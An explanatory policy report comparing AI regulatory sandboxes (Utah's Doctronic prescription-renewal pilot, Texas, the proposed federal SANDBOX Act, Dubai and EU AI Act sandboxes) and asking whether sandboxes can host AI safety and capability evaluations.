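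## Which AI sandboxes suspend legal rules, and on what terms?

The FCA and the RBI can relax only their own rules in a sandbox. Utah's AI office, together with the agency responsible, can also set aside state statutes. It takes applications by email at any time for any AI product that a state rule blocks. Texas has passed a similar law, Senator Ted Cruz has proposed a federal version, and Dubai opened a sandbox in October 2026 that may include exemptions. Of these schemes, only Utah's has results to examine, mostly from one company that renews prescriptions.

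### How Utah grants relief

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in May 2024 and revised its powers two years later. Under the Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), in force since 6 May 2026, a company can apply for a "regulatory mitigation agreement", which lets it use an AI product that a state law or rule would otherwise block. The company must show that it has the expertise and money to run the test, that the potential benefits to consumers may outweigh the risks, and that the test is suitably small.

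The head of the agency that regulates the field must also sign any agreement in which the office grants relief. For medical products, that agency is usually the Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses the state's doctors and nurses. An agreement initially lasts at most 12 months, but the office can now extend it twice, for a total of up to three years. The office must audit the company regularly during the test and can end the agreement at any time, for any reason.

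The 2026 law also added a milder option, the "joint interpretation agreement", in which the office and the agency clarify how an existing rule applies to a product. Like the FCA's individual guidance, it does not remove anyone's protections.

Utah's first agreements covered a mental health app that schools can offer to teenagers (ElizaChat, 2024) and a tool that helps diagnose dental conditions (Dentacor, 2025), according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*. Health is still the dominant field, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* attributes this to the large number of rules on clinical care, many of them older than the technology.

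### The Doctronic agreement

Doctronic runs a medical chatbot and a video service that connects patients with doctors. It wanted its AI to renew prescriptions for people with long-term conditions, a job that Utah law reserves for licensed professionals. Doctronic argued that renewals are mostly routine and take up doctors' time, and that all but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care doctors in at least some areas. The two state bodies and the company signed the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) on 23 and 24 October 2025.

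The Division of Professional Licensing promises that for 12 months it will take no action against Doctronic for letting its AI authorise renewals, and it relaxes several duties in the state's telehealth law. It also promises not to discipline a doctor whose name appears on a renewal if the doctor relied on the AI and had no direct contact with the patient. All other laws still apply, including those on privacy, data protection and cybersecurity.

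The AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new medicine, change a dose or handle controlled substances, which are drugs restricted by law because people may misuse them. The agreement lists about 190 permitted medicines. Most are familiar treatments for conditions such as high blood pressure and allergies, but the list also includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. A mistake with either can cause a stroke or serious bleeding.

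A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Doctronic checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. The AI then asks why the patient takes the medicine, whether it works, what side effects they have noticed, and what else they take. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the AI sends the renewal to a pharmacy. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor.

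Doctors check less as the test proceeds:

| Phase | Renewals covered | What doctors check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The original condition of 250 patients would have meant one or two cases for each of the 190 medicines on the list. The office later changed it, and each group of medicines now needs 250 renewals of its own before it can leave phase 1. The office must also approve the move.

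Doctronic reports every month on how many requests its AI accepted and refused, how often doctors agreed, and what users complained about. The agreement names these measures but sets no pass mark for them. Under a stricter, later agreement with another company, Legion Health, doctors must agree with the AI in more than 98% of the first 250 cases and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

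### Five months of results

After about three months, Doctronic was still in phase 1 and nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who attacked the system had found potential weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

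TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports figures the state later published for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and for the other 9% they wanted more information first, such as a laboratory result. They thought 31% of the cases passed to them had not needed a doctor.

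Out of every 100 requests, the AI would have renewed six or seven prescriptions that a doctor was not yet ready to renew, and sent about nine others to a doctor unnecessarily. An agreement rate of 91% would not meet Legion's 98% threshold, if the two companies count agreement the same way. It is also well below the 99.2% match on treatment plans that Doctronic reported in its application, from its own study of 500 urgent-care cases. Those were different medical tasks, but the gap is a good reason for a regulator to collect its own data.

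Doctors also disagree with one another. Utah's AI office told the state's Medical Licensing Board, in a presentation titled *Healthcare AI*, that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other, and that most disagreements carried only mild risk. If so, 91% may be about as high as the score can go, and Legion's threshold may be unrealistic. Agreement between doctors is still an imperfect measure, because two doctors can both miss the same drug interaction. A better measure would compare patients' outcomes with those of similar patients who renewed in the usual way.

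### The medical board objects

Utah's Medical Licensing Board learned of the agreement only after the state had made it, according to a letter the board sent on 20 April (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, asking the state to suspend the pilot. They argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision in which a doctor reconsiders the dose, side effects and possible interactions. The state refused the next day because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, according to News From The States.

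Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) warned that a doctor's review would eventually become occasional instead of continuous. Some arithmetic supports this concern. Suppose that in phase 3 the AI renews 1,000 prescriptions in a month and makes a serious mistake in ten of them. If doctors check a random 5%, they have about a 60% chance of missing all ten. With a 10% sample, the chance is still about 35%. Complaints and pharmacists would catch some of the mistakes, but the monthly sample is an unreliable way to find rare ones.

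Phase 1 can't rule out such mistakes either. Even if doctors found no serious error in 250 renewals, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2%, by the same rule of thumb applied to SmartGuideline's hallucinations.

The state did change the pilot. It arranged for a third party to validate Doctronic's data, strengthened the requirements on access to patients' health records, and clarified who is liable. It also removed butalbital and flecainide from the list of medicines. Butalbital is a sedative used in some headache pills and can be habit-forming, while flecainide is a heart drug that can itself cause dangerous heart rhythms. The board now has a working group that discusses proposals with the AI office before approval. These changes are improvements, but most of them could have been in place before the first patient enrolled.

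### From renewals to new prescriptions

Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three more agreements, which the office announced on 5 October 2026. August AI will renew prescriptions, much as Doctronic does. Expect Fitness will use AI to plan pelvic floor exercises for women, including those recovering from childbirth. Nolla Health's AI will diagnose mild to moderate acne and prescribe creams for it. In about a year, Utah has gone from letting AI renew doctors' prescriptions to letting it write new ones.

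Acne cream is low-risk, and the office's conditions are stricter than Doctronic's original ones. In the first stage, two doctors must independently approve every prescription. To advance, a company needs at least 95% agreement and no cases where the AI missed a condition that should have stopped it from prescribing. The company must report any severe injury or critical failure within 24 hours, and doctors then go back to reviewing every prescription.

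The office has about 40 further proposals to assess. Two large health systems, Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health, have signed general agreements that will let them test AI tools and report back. An Intermountain executive expects up to 40% of today's providers to retire by 2035 and sees AI as one way to help make up for the loss, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026).

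The first 12 months of Doctronic's pilot ended in October 2026. In late November the office's FAQ still listed that month as the end date and didn't indicate whether the office had extended it.

### Texas

Texas's sandbox is part of the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, which took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the National Law Review, a company can test an AI system without a licence or permit it would otherwise need if the state's Department of Information Resources and every agency concerned approve. Under the Texas *Business and Commerce Code*, a test can last up to 36 months without an extension, whereas a company in Utah needs two extensions to reach a third year. The department can extend a test for "good cause", and the code sets no limit on the extension.

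The act's prohibitions still apply in the sandbox. They include bans on AI intended to encourage self-harm or crime, to discriminate unlawfully, or to produce sexual images of children. These bans are sensible, but they concern deliberate misuse and would do little for someone harmed by a product made in good faith that doesn't work.

The department is supposed to consult a new Texas Artificial Intelligence Council, whose duties include watching for undue influence by technology companies, according to Ogletree Deakins. Months after the law took effect, the state had not appointed the council's members, GovTech reported. Counsel Stack's *Artificial Intelligence System Sandbox Program* (2026) sets out a separate Texas sandbox for AI that public bodies and their suppliers want to try.

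### A federal waiver

States can't waive federal law. Both federal and state law technically bar AI programs from handling prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), and Doctronic's pilot can run partly because the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. This leaves the business at risk, since the agency could change its position.

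Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced on 10 September 2025 as U.S. Congress' *S. 2750* (2025), would let a company apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to have a federal rule waived or modified. The company would have to explain the expected benefits, the foreseeable risks and how it plans to reduce those risks. The office would coordinate the review with the agencies whose rules are involved, with deadlines as short as 90 days, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2750*. A waiver would last up to two years, and the company could renew it for a total of up to ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Unveils SANDBOX Act to Ease Federal AI Rules*. The programme would end after 12 years.

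A ten-year waiver is twenty times as long as a typical FCA test. After ten years, a company may have millions of customers who depend on the product, and the government would struggle to restore the rule, as Canadian regulators did with crypto platforms. The bill requires annual reports to Congress on the waivers. Congress could use them to fix a bad rule long before the ten years were up, but it would not have to.

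Cruz says that a sandbox "is not a free pass" and that consumer protection, contract and copyright law would still apply, IAPP reports. The chip designer Arm supports the bill because it expects a clear waiver process to reduce uncertainty, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Industry Leaders, Policy Experts Back Chairman Cruz’s AI Policy Framework*. The NCLC, a US consumer law centre, joined a letter opposing the bill and objected to waivers of federal law for up to a decade. PolicySoup's *S. 2750 (119th) Bill Overview* lists the bill as still in committee in June 2026.

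### Britain and Dubai

In October 2025 the UK government asked for views on an AI Growth Lab, in which firms from any sector could test AI products under temporary changes to the law, going further than the FCA's waivers. The government left open whether it or the existing regulators would run the lab. It suggested that some protections, such as human rights, workers' rights and intellectual property, should never be open to change. Utah's statute has no such list, and the state decides which laws to protect in each agreement.

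The Dubai Future Foundation, a government body, launched its AI Sandbox on 28 October 2026, according to WAM (2026), the Emirati state news agency. The sandbox is open to products for almost any industry, including education, health, transport, tourism and media, provided the company has at least a basic working version and is nearly ready to sell it. Companies receive technical, commercial and regulatory advice. They may also be exempted from a legal rule if the authority responsible for that rule approves. Applications close on 18 December.

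| Scheme | Who must agree | What they can relax | Longest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | AI office and the agency responsible | State laws and rules that impede the product | 1 year, plus two 1-year extensions |
| Texas | Department of Information Resources and each agency concerned | State licences, permits and other rules | 3 years, or longer for good cause |
| SANDBOX Act (bill) | White House science office, working with federal agencies | Federal rules | 2 years, renewable up to 10 |
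| Dubai | The authority responsible for the rule | Depends on the product | Not announced |

### Who answers for harm?

In Utah, an injured patient can still sue. The regulatory relief binds only the state's licensing division, and companies may not broadly disclaim liability in their terms of use. Companies must carry insurance that covers the AI's mistakes or show that they can pay from their own funds. Doctronic's insurance policy holds the AI to the same standard as a doctor, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review. The state accepts no liability for what participants do.

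The doctors' position is less clear. The AI office says a licensed doctor stands behind every renewal and that those doctors' licensing standards are "untouched". But in the Doctronic agreement, the licensing division promised not to discipline doctors who merely lend their names to the AI's renewals. A patient could perhaps win damages from such a doctor, but the state would have given up its usual way to stop a careless one from practising. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, also found the contract unclear about Doctronic's own accountability for injuries. She now sits on the state's advisory group for AI in healthcare.

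A right to sue is a poor substitute for a licensing rule. Licensing is meant to prevent the injury, whereas a lawsuit begins after it, and the patient has to discover the mistake, prove it and pay a lawyer. Reporting harm quickly can at least protect later patients. Doctronic's original agreement requires it to report harm but sets no deadline. Utah's newest agreements require a report within 24 hours, and the SANDBOX Act would require one within 72.

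### What suspending a rule can teach

Supporters say that a waiver lets a government find out whether an old rule still does any good, and Utah's AI office gives this as its main reason for granting relief. That requires the rule to stop operating, which it had not really done in Doctronic's first five months. A licensed practitioner still had to authorise every renewal, as the suspended rule was meant to ensure. Phase 2 would be the first real test of the rule, because the results so far show a fair amount about the AI's judgement but almost nothing about whether patients are safe without the doctor.

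Utah shows some signs of learning from its sandbox. The year after its agreement with ElizaChat, the office supported a 2025 law that sets standards for mental health chatbots. The timing suggests a connection but doesn't prove one, since many states were worried about such chatbots then.

Critics say that waivers remove protection from people who never chose to take part. This is not a strong objection to the Doctronic pilot, because patients must acknowledge that they are dealing with an AI before they can use it, can ask for a doctor at any point, and can renew their prescription elsewhere, although that last option is less useful in a county with hardly any doctors. The objection is much stronger for products that one person uses on another. If a state waived a rule for software that screens job applicants, the applicants would bear the risk of a test that their prospective employer had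 agreed to. Utah's law requires each agreement to specify any disclosures owed to consumers, but not the consent of everyone the product affects. The same gap would matter more under the SANDBOX Act, whose waivers could cover the whole country.

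## What does a sandbox under the EU AI Act offer?

A firm in an EU AI sandbox gets advice from a public authority, supervised tests, protection from some fines, and a written record it can later use to show that its product complies with the law. The benefit to the firm depends largely on how much weight others give that record. Unlike Utah's sandbox, the EU's sandboxes do not suspend legal rules.

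The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, puts heavy duties on providers of "high-risk" AI systems, the companies that develop these systems and sell them under their own names. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as software that helps an employer choose whom to hire. Others are safety components of products that EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. The provider must train the system on suitable data, document how it works and manage its quality. Before launch, the system must go through a conformity assessment, which shows that it meets the act's requirements. For some products, this involves a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to do these checks.

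Most of these duties do not apply yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring software, and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, as Pala (2026) reports in *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*. Until then, firms can use a sandbox to prepare.

### Who has to open one

Every member state must have at least one national AI sandbox running by 2 August 2027, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*. A state can run its own, share one with other states, or join an existing one that serves its firms equally well. It may add regional or local sandboxes and must give the authorities enough resources to run them. The European Data Protection Supervisor may open a sandbox for EU institutions, and the AI Office may do so for certain systems built on general-purpose models. Firms take part voluntarily.

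The original deadline was 2 August 2026. According to Marcelin, a year before that date the legal scholar Deirdre Ahern counted one state with a working sandbox (Spain), five that were setting one up, four that had said they would, and 16 that had announced no plans. These total 26 of the 27 member states. The count predates the new deadline, which may have led some states to slow down. The AI Office must publish and update a list of planned and existing sandboxes, which should make progress easier to follow.

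Spain's sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems. In December 2025, the Spanish AI supervisor, AESIA, published guidelines on complying with the act, based on its experience with the sandbox. Companies that never joined the sandbox can use them too. An employer or hospital that wanted to buy one of the 12 systems would still need test results showing how often it made mistakes.

Germany ran a pilot before opening a permanent scheme. The federal network agency, the federal data protection commissioner and the state of Hesse used it to test the conditions for a sandbox, according to the state's digital ministry (Ministerium für Digitalisierung und Innovation des Landes Hessen, 2026). Including the commissioner made sense because Article 57 gives data protection authorities a part in supervising any system that processes personal data.

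*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* set the new deadline in July 2026, as part of a wider package of amendments. According to the regulation, complying with the act had become harder than expected because technical standards, national authorities and assessment systems were late. Marcelin adds that states had to design their sandboxes and train staff without detailed rules from the European Commission. The Commission adopted those rules on 10 November 2026, more than three months after the original deadline. States now have less than nine months to apply them.

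### The plan, the test and the power to stop it

As in finance, the firm and the authority first agree a sandbox plan. The European Commission's draft of the detailed rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), listed what the plan should contain, including an end date, the aims of the test, the legal requirements it covers, and whether the system uses personal data. Where necessary, the plan would also set out safeguards and a procedure for reporting serious incidents.

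In its financial sandbox, the FCA mostly wants to know whether a product works for customers. An EU authority also helps the firm work out what the act requires of its product and whether its safeguards are good enough. It looks for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, such as the right not to suffer discrimination.

The test can take place in real-world conditions under supervision. Since the July amendments, the plan for real-world testing has been part of the sandbox plan rather than separate. Tests have no standard time limit. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 58*, the length should suit the project's complexity and scale, and the authority may extend it. That flexibility would have helped the firms in Britain's first AI Airlock, several of which ran short of time, but it also makes it easier for a test to run longer than necessary.

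If a test reveals a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, that risk must be reduced. If it cannot be reduced effectively, the authority may temporarily or permanently suspend the test or remove the firm from the sandbox. According to newmoney, the authority must then inform the AI Office and, under the final rules, give its reasons without undue delay.

A sandbox under the EU AI Act gives firms more certainty than they have in Utah, which matters when they decide whether to invest in a long test. It doesn't leave the public much worse off, because the authority keeps all its ordinary powers over the firm during the test.

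### Fines and liability

A firm in an EU sandbox remains liable for any damage its test causes to other people, but the authorities cannot fine it for breaching the AI Act as long as it keeps to its sandbox plan and the conditions of participation and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. A firm that misunderstands an unclear requirement can therefore correct its mistake without a penalty.

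The protection can extend to other laws, such as data protection law, but only if the authority responsible for that law actively supervised the test and gave guidance on how to comply. Leaving out the data protection authority to save time would be unwise, even apart from the AI Act's requirement to involve it. Data protection law already applies in full, but the high-risk duties for stand-alone systems don't start until December 2027, so a fine for misusing personal data may be the bigger danger until then.

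An EU sandbox's protection from fines is much narrower than the relief Utah gave Doctronic. A firm in the sandbox still has to work towards meeting every requirement, and the authority can still tell it to fix problems. The people affected by a test therefore keep more of their legal protection, but regulators learn less about whether a rule is needed. They can still report that firms find a requirement impossible or pointless, and each authority's annual report may recommend changes to the act.

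### How firms get in

Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/2487 sets the common rules for admission. Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026) contains its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law. Any provider covered by the AI Act can apply. According to newmoney, the system must not be on the market yet, unless the provider has changed it substantially. A provider can also apply with a deployer, an organisation that will use the system.

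Authorities choose among eligible applicants by considering:

- whether the firm needs the sandbox, for example because a legal requirement is unclear or it has nowhere to test;
- how much regulators would learn, and how far the lessons would apply to the rest of the sector;
- whether the project serves the public interest;
- how mature the proposal is;
- how innovative the system is.

Most of these criteria resemble the FCA's, but the FCA has no equivalent of the second one. An EU authority can prefer a firm whose problem is shared by hundreds of others over one with an unusual problem. This is a good use of scarce staff, though applicants can't easily predict how much a regulator expects to learn.

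The EU also defines innovation broadly. A familiar type of product can qualify if it has a new way of meeting legal requirements, protecting fundamental rights or improving safety. An ordinary program for sorting CVs might therefore be admitted because it has a new method for detecting discrimination. The FCA often rejects products that resemble existing ones, so it might be less likely to admit such a program.

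Applicants must receive a decision within three months. If the authority rejects them, they can appeal, see their file and demand reasons. The FCA and the RBI offer no appeal. The right to appeal is valuable to a firm that the authority has misunderstood, but each appeal takes up time that staff could have spent on tests.

The cost of joining depends on the applicant:

| Applicant | Fee | Priority |
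|---|---|---|
| Small and medium-sized firms, including start-ups | None, except for exceptional costs | Yes, if they have an office or branch in the EU |
| Public bodies | None, except for exceptional costs | No |
| Larger companies | Up to the actual cost of the services | No |
| Firms based outside the EU | A fee, plus the cost of a representative in the EU | No |

The sandboxes are open to all subjects, but an authority may periodically focus on several sectors that are strategically important or where the act is hard to apply. The Commission's draft would have let authorities choose such sectors every year, but the final recitals use the word "periodically", which gives authorities more freedom over timing. Authorities must still keep access broad, so a state could not limit its only national sandbox to health and transport, for example.

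The three-month limit for answering an application starts when the firm applies, so it suits an always-open scheme better than one with long application windows. If a window stays open for two months, the authority has only one month after it closes to compare all the applications and answer a firm that applied on the first day.

### What the exit report is worth

At the end, the authority writes an exit report on the firm's activities, the results and the lessons learned. If the firm asks, the authority also gives it written proof of the activities it completed successfully. The firm can use both documents in its conformity assessment, or later to answer questions from a market surveillance authority, which checks products on sale. Notified bodies and market surveillance authorities must take the documents "positively into account" and speed up the assessment "to a reasonable extent". Article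 57 doesn't specify how much time this should save, so a firm can't plan its launch around it.

According to Europalov, leaving a sandbox does not give a firm approval to sell its product or a presumption of conformity. Under that presumption, authorities treat a product as compliant unless there is evidence that it isn't. Firms can get it by following harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A firm that follows such a standard can therefore be in a stronger legal position than one that has spent a year in a sandbox.

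It is probably right that an exit report carries no presumption of conformity. A standard is public, applies to everyone, and has been through wide consultation, while an exit report records what one authority concluded about one product, perhaps after months of close work with the company that made it. If the report carried that presumption, a friendly or overworked authority could do real damage. But the standards are late, and until they are published, advice from a sandbox may be the best official guidance a firm can get.

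Outsiders may see few of these reports. An authority can publish one only if the firm explicitly agrees. The Commission and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where member states coordinate their work on the act, also need the firm's consent to read it. A firm whose test went badly has little reason to agree, so the published reports will probably make the sandboxes look better than they are. The authorities' annual reports should partly correct this, since they must cover incidents as well as good practice, and the public can read at least a summary.

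### A hiring system from application to launch

Suppose a company with 40 employees has written a program that ranks job applicants by their CVs, and a supermarket chain wants to use it. The two apply to a sandbox together on 1 September 2027. They explain that they don't know how to show the program treats women fairly, particularly women returning to work after having children. Many makers of hiring software have the same problem, so regulators would learn something useful. Because it is small, the company pays nothing and gets priority.

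The authority has to answer by 1 December, one day before the high-risk rules start to apply. Once they apply, the company can't launch without a conformity assessment. A state that opens its sandbox at the August deadline leaves only four months for admission, planning and testing before the rules take effect, so an answer on 1 December comes too late for the sandbox to help the company before then.

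The company, the authority and the data protection authority agree on a plan. First, the company runs its program on old applications and compares its rankings with the people the chain hired. This test is cheap and safe, but if recruiters favoured men in the past, a program that copies their choices would still score well.

The program then goes through a three-month real-world test. It ranks everyone who applies for a job, but recruiters make their choices without seeing the rankings, so its mistakes can't affect who gets hired. Britain's MHRA used the same precaution for medical AI in hospitals.

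Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply. The program would have shortlisted 60 of the men (30%) and 42 of the women (21%), a gap of 9 percentage points. Some of that could be chance, and a rough margin of error is:

*margin of error ≈ 2 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)*

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of men and women shortlisted, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers who applied. The margin is almost 9 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from nearly zero to about 18 points. This is worrying enough that the company looks for the cause. It finds that the program marks people down for gaps in employment, which are more common among women. It removes this penalty and repeats the test with 400 new applicants.

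This time the program shortlists 54 of the 200 men (27%) and 50 of the 200 women (25%). The gap has shrunk to 2 points, but the margin of error is still almost 9, so the program might favour men by as much as 11 points or women by as much as 7. The company could accurately write in the exit report that the test found no significant difference, but a reader could easily take that to mean the program is fair. Halving the margin would take four times as many applicants, or 1,600. The company could ask for an extension to find them. If it doesn't, it should at least state the margin in the report.

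Sex bias is fairly easy to check for because most employers already record sex. To check for ethnic bias, the company would need sensitive personal data that it normally shouldn't hold. The EU AI Act allows providers to process such data to detect and correct bias, but only in exceptional cases, when strictly necessary and with safeguards. The data protection authority can help the company decide whether its test qualifies.

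While the rankings are hidden from recruiters, the company can't tell whether recruiters would trust the program too much, as the hospital staff in Glasgow may have come to trust their X-ray software. To find out, it has to show them the rankings, and then a mistake could keep an applicant from getting a job. The financial sandboxes would cap the loss and compensate the customer, but it is hard to put a price on a job that the applicant might not have got anyway.

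The authority and the company must therefore agree on other safeguards for the applicants' rights. They could have a second recruiter read every CV that the program ranks low, and let applicants opt out. The AI Act generally requires informed consent from people involved in real-world tests outside a sandbox, which goes further than Utah's law. Asking for consent would be sensible here too, though it is weak protection for job applicants, since someone who badly needs work may be afraid to refuse.

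The company leaves the sandbox in the summer of 2028 with its exit report and starts the conformity assessment. The AI Act lets providers of hiring software do this assessment themselves, without a notified body, so there is no outside check for the exit report to speed up. The report does help the company prepare its documents properly, and it would be useful evidence if a market surveillance authority later questioned the program. A medical device manufacturer that needs a notified body has more to gain, because that body may be able to rely on some of the sandbox's results.

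Once the assessment is complete, the company can sell the program across the EU. If the program turns out to discriminate, the company can't defend itself by saying that the authority approved it.

### Testing without joining

The company could also have run its real-world test without the sandbox. Article 60 of the AI Act has allowed this since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*. The article covers uses on the act's high-risk list, including employment, education and critical infrastructure (WilmerHale, *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union’s AI Act*, 2024). The company would need to write a real-world testing plan and meet the act's conditions, but it could work directly with the supermarket chain.

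The July 2026 amendments widened this option. Article 60 now also covers high-risk systems in products such as medical devices. A new Article 60a lets member states allow real-world tests of AI in products that have their own approval systems, such as cars and aircraft. A state must first write detailed requirements for the tests and notify the Commission.

These changes are convenient for firms, but they give them less reason to join a sandbox. A firm that tests on its own gives up the authority's guidance, the protection from fines and the exit report, but it avoids the selection process and doesn't have to spend months explaining its product's weaknesses to officials who may later investigate it. A large company with good lawyers could reasonably decide not to join.

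Marcelin cites Claudio Novelli and colleagues, who argue that a sandbox must balance its conditions carefully to attract innovators and still ensure compliance. They discuss, among other features, a streamlined conformity assessment for firms that leave the sandbox. The new rules partly provide this, but a promise to speed up assessment "to a reasonable extent" is a weak incentive, especially for firms that assess themselves.

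The incentive is stronger for small firms, because they get in free and many can't afford specialist legal advice. If the EU's sandboxes attract mostly small firms with real legal questions, they will be working as legislators intended. But regulators may then learn little from them about the large companies whose systems affect the most people.

### Enough staff, and equally strict

A sandbox can fail even if firms want to join. Marcelin cites a World Bank report on financial sandboxes, which warns that extra administrative work and a lack of resources could outweigh the benefits. *Policy Brief AI Regulatory Sandbox*, from the German appliedAI Institute, recommends that sandboxes have their own resources and teams from several disciplines, and work closely with outside experts. An authority examining a hiring program, for example, needs people who understand statistics and employment law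 as well as AI.

The EU's rules don't fully resolve this problem. Under Article 58, sandboxes must "keep up with demand", but the recitals of the implementing regulation let an authority consider its capacity when it decides how many firms to accept. In practice, capacity will probably limit admissions, since an authority can't supervise tests without staff. Fees won't help much, because the firms with priority don't pay them. If all 27 member states ran sandboxes as large as Spain's, they would have room for 324 systems at a time. That might be enough to answer many common questions, but most companies would have to learn from published guidance.

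Sharing is the most promising option for small states. Several countries can set up one sandbox and pool their experts, and the Commission can provide technical support and tools. Authorities can also send firms to existing test facilities instead of building their own. Members of a joint sandbox still have to agree on who decides and who pays, and financial regulators' failed attempt to run joint tests suggests that this is difficult.

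Some states may be stricter than others, and Marcelin notes that firms might deliberately choose an easier sandbox. To address this, the final rules set common selection criteria and standard templates, which authorities may change only where strictly necessary. The Commission's draft only asked authorities to take the templates into account.

Templates make the paperwork uniform, but authorities can fill them in with very different degrees of care. One might ask the hiring company for 1,600 applicants, while another might accept 400. Participation in one state's sandbox has the same legal effect throughout the EU, which saves firms from repeating tests in every country but also makes an easy sandbox more attractive.

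The limited force of an exit report is the best safeguard against a lax authority. A notified body in a strict country must take such a report into account but can still conclude that 400 applicants were too few. The Commission and the Board will also evaluate the sandboxes together. They could more easily spot a lax authority if they could read every exit report without asking the firm first.

### Sandboxes outside the AI Act

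The AI Act leaves other sandboxes in place, and on 4 December 2026 the member states agreed a non-binding Council Recommendation on regulatory sandboxes in general. According to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*, the recommendation calls on states to set clear conditions on who can take part, who is liable, who owns the intellectual property, how to protect confidential information, and how a product gets to market after the test. It also calls for procedures to stop experiments that fail or could cause harm.

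Some products may need both kinds of sandbox, because the Recommendation allows exemptions and the AI Act's sandboxes don't. For example, a delivery robot might need a sandbox under the AI Act to clarify what its software must do, and a national one to get an exemption from a traffic rule. The AI Act requires the authorities in charge of the two sandboxes to cooperate, but the company would still have to satisfy both authorities.

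Writing in October, Divissenko saw the Commission's proposal as more than an effort to coordinate national schemes, calling it "a quiet attempt at bottom-up regulatory simplification". On this view, national experiments would show which rules are unnecessary, and the EU could then simplify them. That could work for a rule that a sandbox has suspended, but it is less likely to work for the AI Act, because its sandboxes help firms comply with the rules instead of testing what happens without them.

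It would also require evidence that countries can compare. The Recommendation includes guidance on collecting and analysing the results of experiments, and encourages states and the Commission to develop joint guidance on evaluating sandboxes. The joint guidance could help fill the gap in evidence on harm to customers if it included a common set of figures for every sandbox to publish.

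## Can an always-open, theme-neutral sandbox host capability and safety evaluations?

An always-open sandbox can host safety evaluations of AI products, and a scheme in Singapore already arranges them on roughly those terms. It is less suited to capability evaluations, which need skills and legal powers that most sandbox authorities lack. Open intake solves only the problem of timing, and an authority still has to decide how much testing is enough. In the EU hiring example, 400 applicants were too few to show whether a program was fair.

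### What an evaluation needs

An evaluation that informs a release decision has seven requirements. A scheme like the FCA's always-open sandbox already meets some of them, and funding would allow it to meet several more.

| Requirement | What an always-open sandbox usually has | What would close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Deep access to the system | Whatever the firm agrees to show | A condition of entry, plus a contract or law for a model the firm rents |
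| Skilled testers | Case officers who know the sector's rules | Money and staff |
| Secure computing | Seldom any of its own | Money |
| Agreed test methods | A separate plan for each firm | Research and staff time |
| A threshold fixed beforehand | Success criteria in the sandbox plan | Stricter plans |
| Repeat tests after updates | No window to wait for, but no hold on firms that have left | Staff, and a law for products already on sale |
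| Someone who acts on the result | Power to end the test | A law, unless the product needs a licence |

What testers can find depends on their level of access. A tester who uses the bank's debt chatbot through its web page sees only the answers. If the chatbot recommends a ruinous loan, the tester can't tell whether the model made the mistake, a filter failed, or the link to the customer's account returned the wrong balance. A capability evaluation also needs the model without its filters, or testers may measure only how often it refuses. The bank can give testers full access to everything it built itself, but not to a model that belongs to another company.

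Whether a sandbox can get skilled testers depends mostly on its funding. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes EU sandboxes that only give legal guidance from those that also test the product. A regulator can give the guidance itself, but to run the tests it has to hire technical experts or pay independent evaluators. That takes time as well as money, because AI companies want to hire the same people.

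Agreed testing methods are harder to obtain. Several countries began a joint exercise on testing AI agents from the earlier finding that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes", according to the UK government's AI Security Institute. A tester who gives a model ten attempts instead of one, or a better search tool, may reach the opposite conclusion about what it can do. NIST, the US standards institute, was still taking comments in autumn 2026 on a draft framework for building custom evaluations, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). Custom evaluations suit a sandbox that takes any product, but they make products harder to compare.

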